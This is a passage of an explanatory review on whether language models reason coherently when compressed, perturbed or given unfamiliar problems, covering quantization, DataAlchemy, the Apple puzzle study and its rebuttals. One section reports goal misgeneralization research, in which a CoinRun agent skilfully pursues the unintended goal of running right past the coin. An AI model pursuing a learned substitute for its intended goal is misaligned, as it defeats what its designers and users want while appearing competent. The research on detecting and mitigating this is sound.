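# Testing whether AI systems still reason coherently when compressed, disturbed or used outside their training

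## What the tests ask and how they stress a system

Robustness tests check how well a system performs in conditions where its developers did not measure it. When the system reasons by writing out steps or carrying out a plan, researchers can check its answers and also whether the steps still fit together.

A company might pick a language model for its high scores on published mathematics and planning tests, then save money by running a compressed copy that needs only a quarter of the memory. Some of the documents and search results the copy receives might contain errors, and staff might soon give it work unlike anything in the tests. It would then be unclear how much the company could infer from the original scores. This situation is ordinary. Jørgensen (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Language Models*, notes that publishing compressed copies has become a common way to distribute models. In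 March 2025, the public repository Hugging Face held more than 1.5 million models, a large share of them compressed copies.

### Coherence and correctness

Reasoning is coherent when its steps follow from one another and the answer follows from the steps. If a system acts, its actions must also follow its plan, and the plan must stay consistent across repeated runs. An agent that plans to back up some files before deleting them, and then deletes them first, has acted incoherently even if nobody needed the files. An answer is correct when it matches the truth. Coherence and correctness can each occur without the other, even in a simple arithmetic problem. Suppose five boxes hold twelve eggs each, and eight eggs break. How many whole eggs remain?

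| Case | Written steps | Answer given | Correct? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 8 = 52 | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| Miscopied answer | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 8 = 52 | 54 | No | No: the steps are sound, but the answer does not follow from them |
| Lucky errors | 5 × 12 = 70; 70 − 8 = 52 | 52 | Yes | No: both steps are false, and the mistakes cancel |

Coherent reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. If a model misreads the question as saying that six eggs broke, then reasons correctly from there to an answer of 54, its only mistake is the misreading.

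A marker who looks only at the final number accepts a correct answer reached through lucky errors and rejects one that was miscopied after perfect arithmetic. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) work this way because a program can easily compare two answers, while judging the steps takes a person or another model. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a broad comparison of compression methods, scores reasoning by this kind of exact match. A drop in such a score does not by itself show whether the model got worse at arithmetic or at carrying the result of its last step into the answer. A steady score can also hide damage if lucky errors replace sound work.

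### Weights, tokens and written reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of stored numbers called weights, and passes the result on. These results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, called training data, and adjust the weights until it predicts each next token well. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again.

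A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so a useful early step can help later ones and a false one remains in that text. People first obtained such chains by asking for them in the prompt. Reasoning models learn to write them in training, as Sui, Chuang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Overthinking*. Developers fine-tune the models on examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. For DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, much of the reward came from fixed rules for mathematics and programming problems.

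These models are large. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek-R1's size as 685 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights in the sense used here. Even a model a tenth of that size is awkward to run, because 70 billion weights stored at 32 bits each fill about 280 gigabytes of memory, by Jørgensen's calculation. At 4 bits each, they would fill about 35 gigabytes.

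### Four ways to compress a model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Mozaffari (2026), in *Compression Trinity*, a doctoral thesis on compression, gives 32 or 16 bits as the usual starting point and 8 or 4 as the usual target. In the simplest scheme, the software lays an evenly spaced grid over the weights. With $n$ bits and a largest absolute weight of $a$, the spacing, or scale, is

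$$s = \frac{a}{2^{n-1}-1}.$$

For each weight $w$ the software keeps only the whole number nearest to $w/s$, and multiplies it by $s$ again when the model runs.

Suppose one column of a matrix holds the weights 0.06, −0.13, 0.21 and −0.30, and each weight must be stored in 3 bits. The largest magnitude is 0.30, so the scale is 0.30/3 = 0.10 and the grid has seven points from −0.3 to 0.3. If the next column contains a weight of 1.5 and both columns must share one scale, the scale becomes 1.5/3 = 0.50.

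| Original weight | Column's own scale (0.10): stored number | Restored weight | Shared scale (0.50): stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.13 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −3 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.5 |

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a grid step, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) note in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, so a step five times wider allows errors five times larger. In the example, the average error rises from 0.02 to 0.15, and three of the four weights round to zero. The weight of 1.5 doesn't change because it is exactly on the grid, and all the error is in the column of small weights.

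The choice of scale matters more when there are fewer bits. In Jørgensen's 8-bit example, the largest value in a whole matrix is 2.341 and the largest in one part of it is 0.892. The shared scale is 0.0184 and the separate one is 0.0070, both fine enough for many purposes. At 4 bits the same formula gives 0.334 and 0.127, and the choice can determine whether small weights are rounded to zero.

Papers call a single shared scale "per-tensor" and separate scales "per-channel". *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) explains that a channel is a column or a row of the weight matrix, depending on how the layer's equation is written. Engineers can also divide the weights into smaller groups, each with its own scale. In Jørgensen's example, which uses groups of 128 weights, the extra scales add about 0.19 bits of storage per weight.

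Some methods round the activations as well, which is harder because a few activations are far larger than the rest. *SmoothQuant* (2022) reports that these outliers are roughly 100 times as large as most other values. An 8-bit grid has 256 levels, and a channel whose largest value is a hundredth of the overall maximum spans fewer than three of those levels. Cutting off the outliers would make the grid finer, but Jørgensen cites work in which performance fell when researchers did this.

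Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. If size alone decides importance, pruning half of the four sample weights leaves 0, 0, 0.21 and −0.30. This fits the popular "2:4" pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights stay non-zero so that graphics chips can skip the zeros. According to Mozaffari, removing whole rows or blocks speeds up current chips but tends to damage the model more than removing scattered single weights, which gives little speedup.

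Low-rank truncation compresses a whole matrix at once. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each one column multiplied by one row, and sorts them by size. Truncation keeps only the largest $r$ patterns, which can be stored as two thin matrices, $W \approx LR$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, keeping 256 patterns cuts the stored numbers from about 16.8 million to 2.1 million. Mozaffari warns that the method works poorly when a matrix's content is spread over many patterns of similar size. Perhaps for this reason, it often supplements other methods. *Dynamics as Code* (2026) describes recent methods that quantize a matrix first and then add a low-rank correction to recover some of the lost detail.

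Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Unlike the other three methods, which approximate existing weights, distillation produces weights through further training on data that the developers choose. A distilled model may therefore differ from its teacher for reasons unrelated to size. Researchers also differ on which students to include. von Rad and colleagues include only students made directly from part of the teacher, while *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) counts Llama and Qwen models, which other companies had already pretrained, as compressed forms of DeepSeek-R1. Their results on "distillation" are therefore not directly comparable, because they concern different operations.

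### Disturbance and distribution shift

Compression changes the model before anyone uses it, and the change stays the same in every later run. A disturbance is a deliberate change that a tester makes while the model is running. The tester may alter the model's written reasoning, the results a tool such as a search engine returns, or the activations inside the network.

In the egg problem, a tester could wait until the model has written "5 × 12 = 60", replace the 60 with 70, and let the model continue. If it answers 62, it has reasoned coherently from the altered line to a wrong answer. If it corrects the 70 and answers 52, it has recovered. If it answers 52 without mentioning the altered line, the answer is correct, but this suggests that it did not depend on the written steps. Scoring only the final answer would not distinguish this last case from a recovery.

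*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (Kolawole, Jim and colleagues, 2026) uses noise to separate two properties of an error, its size and its persistence, in models that apply one block of weights repeatedly. In one condition, the researchers add random noise to the weights once and keep it, which resembles the rounding used in compression. In the other, they draw new noise at every call and add it to the values entering each layer. A persistent error pushes the same way on every pass, while fresh errors may average out.

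Distribution shift changes the problems while the model and its run stay the same. The new problems may be longer than those in the training data, come from a rarer subject, or use unfamiliar wording for a familiar task. A question full of typing errors also counts, because the errors are there before the model starts. It is hard to know what counts as unfamiliar, since a tester who has not seen the training data can only guess that a problem is new.

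### Retention and perplexity

Researchers often compare a stressed model with the original by reporting retention, which is the stressed model's score divided by the original's on the same test. A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% has a retention of 75%. Von Rad and colleagues average retention across benchmarks, on a scale where 100 means no loss.

Retention can overstate how much ability a compressed model has kept when the original scored only slightly above chance. In *UniComp*, the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B scores 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Random guessing would score about 25%. A compressed copy that had lost every relevant ability would therefore still show a retention of about 75% on that test, which would inflate any average that included it.

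Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute and needs no marked answers, and von Rad and colleagues observe that much of the compression literature relies on it. But it is a limited guide to reasoning, because the model predicts each token after a correct text that someone else wrote, so its own mistakes never accumulate. Kolawole and colleagues caution that a small rise in this kind of prediction error can accompany a collapse in the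 text the model generates by itself.

### Kinds of evidence

The available experiments trade control against realism. Researchers have most control when they train a small model from scratch, because they know every example it has seen, but such a model is very different from the ones people use. Benchmarks on finished models are more realistic, but researchers can't be certain which problems were new to the model. Before-and-after comparisons test a model on the same problems before and after compression, so they can isolate its effect, though usually only on final answers. Interventions on running models come closer to showing cause and effect within the reasoning, because the tester knows exactly what changed and when. By repeating one task many times, researchers can measure how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between runs, a share known as error-incoherence. Reports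 from actual use record failures that researchers hadn't thought to test for, but they generally lack an undisturbed run for comparison.

### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that a model's reasoning is a pattern tied to its training data, because a network trained to predict text has learned what worked solutions look like. On this view, the model answers correctly on problems near that data, but further away its sentences stay fluent while its steps stop following from one another, even on problems that the same method would solve. A model that handles the egg problem perfectly with five boxes could then fail with 4,713 boxes or odd wording. Compression would erase rare patterns while sparing common ones, and the model would follow a false step planted in its reasoning.

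The rival view is that training gives the network a reusable procedure. Multiplying and then subtracting works for any number of boxes, so unfamiliar numbers and wording should do little harm as long as the procedure still applies. A procedure that rests on many weights should also survive moderate damage. Small rounding errors would not change the answer until they reached some limit, beyond which performance would fall steeply, and the model could repair a false step by checking it. Engineering experience gives this view some initial support, as Nagel and colleagues describe neural networks as robust to quantization, with a relatively small loss of accuracy at lower bit-widths. But they measure accuracy, and a well-stored pattern might survive rounding just as well.

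## Models trained from scratch on known data

The two expectations differ most on problems far from the training data, so researchers testing them need to know how far a problem is from that data. They can only guess if the model is already finished and its training data are secret. Even if a web search doesn't find a puzzle, the model could have learned the same solution from a reworded copy. The only way to be certain is to train a small model from random weights on examples the researchers generated themselves.

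### An alphabet with two operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a test environment of this kind called DataAlchemy. Its texts are strings of capital letters, and it has two basic operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The position shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each query gives the model a string and the names of two operations to carry out in order. The model writes the result of the first operation, which serves as its chain of thought, and then the answer.

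The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and tested them at four degrees of novelty. A response counted as an exact match only if every character of both the intermediate string and the answer was correct. Edit distance, a more lenient metric, measures how much of the response would have to change to become correct. The operations in the table are the paper's examples of each degree of novelty.

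| Degree of novelty | Operations in training | Operations in the test | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0 |
| New combination | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Partly new operations | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 0.17 |
| Entirely new operations | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% | 0.30 |

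The two scores of 0% reveal little about how the models reason, because no learner could know what an operation's name means if the operation never appears in training. The new combination is the informative test, because training included both operations, each in first and in second place. A reusable procedure of applying the first named operation and then the second would solve every case.

### Right answers by the wrong route

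Zhao and colleagues also scored the intermediate strings and the answers separately. Some of these tests used a third operation, reversal, which writes the string backwards.

| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
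| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| shift–reverse | reverse–shift | 0% | 0% |
| reverse–shift | shift–reverse | 0% | 0% |

In the new combinations (the top two rows), the models always got the first operation right and almost always got the second one wrong. In the top row, every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so the rule "after a shift, rotate" fitted the data as well as the general procedure did. One model, trained only on rotate–shift, had to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly rotated HUSP to UHFC, but then applied a shift, also without error, and got HFCU instead of rotating back to HUSP.

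The remaining 0.01% appears to be accidental. Zhao and colleagues trace it to strings such as ANAN, which becomes NANA whether one rotates or shifts it. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported score.

The middle rows show the opposite pattern, with right answers and wrong intermediate strings. Suppose a model trained only on rotate–shift is told to shift APPLE and then rotate it. The correct sequence is APPLE, PPLEA, CCYRN. The model rotates first, as in training, and writes APPLE, NCCYR, CCYRN. Both orders end at CCYRN because rotation changes the letters and the shift changes only their positions. The model would therefore get full marks if only its final answer were scored.

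Reversal removes the coincidence, since shifting APPLE and then reversing it gives AELPP, while the opposite order gives LPPAE. Models that had learned one order scored 0% on the other, for both the intermediate string and the answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes came from the coincidence and not from any grasp of what the operations mean. The conclusion is fair for these models, but training on a single pair of operations is a harsh test, because if the same two names appear in the same order in every example, nothing in the data indicates that the names matter.

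### Other lengths, noisy queries and a few new examples

The models also failed on strings of unfamiliar length. After training only on four-letter strings, they had an exact match of 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Asked to rotate and then shift IGLLQ, a model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, dropping a letter to match the length it was trained on. Models similarly did well on the numbers of operations they had trained on and failed on others. Part of the problem was how the researchers had prepared the data. Performance on new lengths improved when they packed the training texts together to expose the model to a range of lengths.

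To test the effect of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the queries. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered symbols rose from 5% to 30%, and insertions lowered it the most. Changes to the letters or the operation names lowered accuracy far more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

Very little extra training repaired the failures on new operations. The models picked them up quickly when only about 15 in every 100,000 training examples were new. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the familiar region. But so few examples cannot contain the answers for most strings, so the models must have already learned something that applied to strings in general and needed only a small correction. In another test, where the letters were familiar but their order was new, fine-tuning helped when the new examples closely resembled the test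 strings but did little once they differed by three edits.

### A bound that is compatible with success

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. Let the loss, a score for how wrong a response is, lie between 0 and $B$. Let $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ be the model's average loss on $n$ training examples and $R_{\text{test}}$ its expected loss on test problems. The distance $\Delta$ between the two sets of problems is their total variation distance, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

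$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one, then $B = 1$. For a model that makes no mistakes on a very large training set, the bound is then close to $2\Delta$. At a distance of 0.1, this guarantees an error rate of at most about 20%, but at 0.5 the limit rises to 100%, which holds for any model.

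DataAlchemy's novel tests lie beyond that point. None of their queries uses a combination of operations that occurred in training, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 200%. Any model satisfies this, even one that answers every query wrong. The theorem also can't rank the three kinds of novel test, because $\Delta$ is 1 for all of them. The factor of 2 can be removed for a loss between 0 and $B$, but the bound is then still 100%. The bound is therefore consistent with the failures but doesn't predict them, so the evidence for the paper's claim has to come from the experiments.

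The proof also has a technical gap. Its last term is valid for a model chosen before the sample was drawn, but training uses that same sample to choose the model. In another of the paper's theorems, the chance of success falls exponentially as novelty increases. That result rests on the assumption that each novel element independently multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, which is already most of the conclusion.

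### From small models to large ones

Whether any of this applies to large language models depends on why the small ones failed. Size alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, the larger models needed fewer new examples to recover but failed in the same way without them. Narrow training could still be the reason, since every model in that range was trained on the same narrow kind of data. Seeing three combinations of two operations gives a network little basis for learning that operations combine freely. A language model is trained on instructions in a vast number of combinations, so it might have learned this.

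Zhao and colleagues tried to close this gap by fine-tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on DataAlchemy's data. Before fine-tuning, both answered at random. Afterwards, both scored 100% on familiar combinations and 0% on tests with partly or entirely new operations. On new combinations of known operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B-Instruct scored 0.01%. After training on two-operation problems, both scored 0% on one-operation problems, and the better model scored 0.26% on three-operation problems.

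So pretraining on a vast range of text did not by itself prevent the models' failures, which counts against the objection about breadth. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, all in one rigid format, and this could have taught the models to ignore abilities they already had. The experiment doesn't show how either model would do if someone explained the two operations in plain English. The chains are also only one intermediate string long, so a model has no room to check its work or try again. Zhao and colleagues concede that an artificial alphabet may miss much of the richness of natural language.

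### When length does carry over

Small models can sometimes handle problems a hundred times longer than any they trained on. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with recurrent models, which carry everything they have read in a memory of fixed size. DataAlchemy's models are instead Transformers, the design behind most language models, in which earlier tokens remain available. Malach and colleagues prove that a recurrent model must fail once a task has too many possible outputs, however long its chain of thought, because a fixed memory can hold only a limited number of states. They therefore gave the models tools for looking things up while solving a problem.

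For addition, the tool was a set of pointers that the model could move along the written digits, reading one at a time. The researchers generated worked examples of long addition with up to five digits and trained the models to reproduce every step. Two recurrent models, Mamba and LSTM, then added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. An answer counted as correct only if every step matched the method.

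In another task, the model had to work out the output of a network of AND and OR operations, using a search command to find where each element occurred. Training covered networks of up to 10 nodes. At 1,000 nodes, Mamba was right 98% of the time, while LSTM and GRU, a third recurrent design, were right 100% of the time. One Transformer scored 5% at 1,000 nodes, and another scored 9% at 500. In the addition task, the model had little or no ability to handle longer numbers when the researchers removed the tool or let the model call it only once.

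In these successes, the error is zero even though the distance in the bound is again 1, as in DataAlchemy's failures, because no thousand-digit sum occurs in training on five-digit ones. The two cases differ in what is new to the model. A model adding long numbers fetches two digits, adds them with the carry, writes the result and moves on. All of these actions were in its training, and only the number of repetitions is new. In DataAlchemy's new combinations, the model must follow a familiar operation with one that never came after it in training. The proof that tool use can give unlimited length also relies on familiar steps, since it requires training to cover most pairs of the model's internal state and the symbol it is reading.

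The results were weaker on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. After training on up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba runs solved 49% of twelve-disk puzzles, and no other design solved puzzles with more than eight. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 255 with eight disks to 4,095 with twelve. Researchers dispute what this puzzle shows about large models.

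### One puzzle out of four

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, gave Transformers no tools and compared four puzzles. The models learned to predict the next position from the current one and the goal. They trained on sizes 1 to 7, and the researchers then tested them on unseen puzzles of those sizes and on sizes 8 to 10. In Block World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the best model solved 97.27% of the familiar sizes and 81.00% of the larger ones. The other three puzzles defeated every model:

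- **Tower of Hanoi:** the best model solved one of nine test puzzles, which had a single disk and needed one move.
- **Checkers Jumping:** the models solved only puzzles that already stood in their final position.
- **River Crossing:** no model solved any puzzle.

The T5 model that succeeded on Block World had been pretrained on web text, so its result does not belong with the others from known data. The same network trained from scratch solved no puzzles of any size. GPT-2 trained from scratch solved 21.82% of puzzles of the sizes used in training and none of the larger ones. The study therefore found no transfer to larger Block World puzzles in models whose whole training is known. It does suggest that training on general text can supply something that a few hundred puzzles cannot, though pretraining helped with only one puzzle in four.

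Mannem and colleagues explain the difference partly by solution length. If a model errs on each move with probability $\varepsilon$, its chance of completing $L$ moves without an error is

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^L.$$

With an error rate of 5%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 60% for a 10-move Block World puzzle, 0.2% for the 120 moves of the largest Checkers Jumping puzzle, and practically zero for the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk tower. This explains why models fail on long solutions, but not why they fail on short ones. The formula predicts about 86% for a two-disk tower, which takes three moves, yet the models solved none. They also solved no River Crossing puzzles of the familiar sizes, which need fewer than four moves on average. The paper's other explanation fits these cases better. Checking a move in Block World only requires checking the tops of two stacks, while River Crossing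 requires checking who is standing with whom on both banks.

Coherence also broke down in two different ways. On Block World puzzles of familiar size, 81% of the fine-tuned GPT-2's failures were loops, in which it repeated legal moves without reaching a solution. On larger puzzles, 91% of its failures were illegal moves. T5 followed the rules even on the larger puzzles, and its rarer failures were mostly loops and early stops.

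### Skill that serves the wrong goal

A system can also keep its skills on unfamiliar problems but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

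Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Here the agent's actions coherently serve one aim, so it would pass a test of coherence alone. The cause resembles the one in DataAlchemy, where two rules fitted the same strings. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent learned to go right, which its designers hadn't intended.

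The goal "go to the end wall" would also have fitted the training levels. To test whether the agent had learned this goal, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

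The agent's raw score could easily be misleading, because a player heading right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a scripted player that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent got it 3.63 percentage points more often, and the paper suggests that even this margin may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

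As in DataAlchemy, a few informative examples helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But improvement was more gradual in a maze where Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. As they widened the area where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

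*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare examples may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and a wrong goal require different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at this one. For example, if coins are out of place in 1% of levels and training stops within 1% of the optimum, an agent with the wrong goal can still score well enough to be accepted.

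Their remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that looks for levels with the highest regret, meaning those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of place, so the adversary selects more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent which nearly minimizes its worst-case regret also scores close to the best possible on any mix of the available levels. Current training methods only approximate this minimization. In their experiments, these methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training but did not always prevent it. The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct in rare levels, where they note that reward functions may be wrong.

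## Finished models on harder and unfamiliar problems

Developers of large language models rarely disclose their training data, so testers can only infer that a problem is new to a finished model. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 papers were easier, but the tested models scored lower. One possible explanation is that the models' training data included the 2024 questions.

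Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on usually look for unfamiliar problems in one of three ways. They can make a familiar puzzle larger, assuming that small examples are common on the web and large ones are rare. They can change the names, numbers or wording of a known problem, so that remembering the original text no longer gives the answer. Or they can build an environment that did not exist when the developers trained the model. This last approach gives the best assurance that a problem is new, but only for a while, because developers can prepare for a new kind of test once they have seen it.

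### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple varied the size of four puzzles that Mannem and colleagues later gave to small Transformers.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding and jumping forwards | $(N+1)^2-1$ |
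| River Crossing | Ferry $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

A simulator checked every move, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each size. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens.

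On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

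The models also reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse. Their reasoning then became shorter, although most models were still far below their token limit. The decline was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take it as a sign of an inherent limit on how these models scale their reasoning effort.

They also ran the simulator on the candidate solutions inside Claude's reasoning text. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the correct solution came late, after several wrong attempts. On the hardest puzzles, no correct candidate appeared, and the model often stuck with an early mistake. This check is more informative than a final score because it rules out that the model had solved the puzzle and then miscopied its answer.

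### Impossible crossings and output limits

In the best-known reply to the Apple study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment, and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later essay in which Lawsen says he meant the comment as "obvious satire" and regretted it when readers took it for serious research. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it a joke full of errors, though he is a party to the dispute, on the Apple study's side. But Kellogg also notes that the joke contained real objections, so each of its claims needs checking.

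The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, and the original study included such cases and marked every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model doing so. The revised version of the Apple paper drops these cases and responds that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists.

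Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using only solvable crossings and giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with two-person boats, although the earlier models had failed with them at three pairs. It also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with only four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

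The 100-pair result is less impressive than it looks, because the puzzle needs no planning when the boat holds four. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, returning for the next. Everyone always travels with their own partner, so no crossing can break the rule, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is across, for a total of 197 trips. This method fails with a boat for three, and the model has to look several moves ahead. The contrast resembles one in models trained from scratch, which were far better at repeating a familiar step many times, as in long addition, than at combining operations in new ways.

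Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen first assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen revised the estimate to about ten tokens per move, with each move written once. At that rate, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and eight need only about 2,600, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight.

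Lawsen then suggested that the models choose to stop early, citing outputs that include remarks about cutting the list short to save space. But a model that stopped for this reason would leave a correct, unfinished list. Shojaee and colleagues found errors around move 40 of the 255 that eight disks require, and usually within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves for ten disks. Abbreviation explains the shrinking effort better than it explains these errors. The models were instructed to write out the full list of moves for every candidate solution while reasoning, and at ten disks each list takes about 10,000 tokens. A model that skipped one or two of these lists would appear to be reasoning much less.

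The comment also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is far harder to find, so a model that followed the instructions may have been working on a harder problem than the one the researchers were marking.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a firm statistical result. Lawsen concludes that the models' reasoning was intact and that they had failed only at typing out the moves.

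However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and its usual solution is a few lines long, so a model could write the program from memory without being able to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether models could follow the solution method by putting it in the prompt. Performance did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. When critics suggested that the prompt hadn't helped because the models already knew the method for this famous puzzle, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar, and got a similar result.

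The two experiments are compatible. The models could state a correct method but couldn't follow it for long. This is a failure of coherence in the sense used here, because their actions stopped following from their plan. Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A user who needs the puzzle solved can let the model write the program and run it. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student using software in an integration exam, where the answer would be right but the teacher would learn nothing about the student. They also doubt that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps can be trusted to coordinate tools on harder problems. Their worry is reasonable, but it is an empirical question that their experiments don't test.

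### How small errors compound

The compounding formula that Mannem and colleagues used for small Transformers might also explain the collapse of large models. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error is fatal, its chance of solving a tower of $N$ disks is

$$P = p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99% |
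|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 97% | 77% | 8% |
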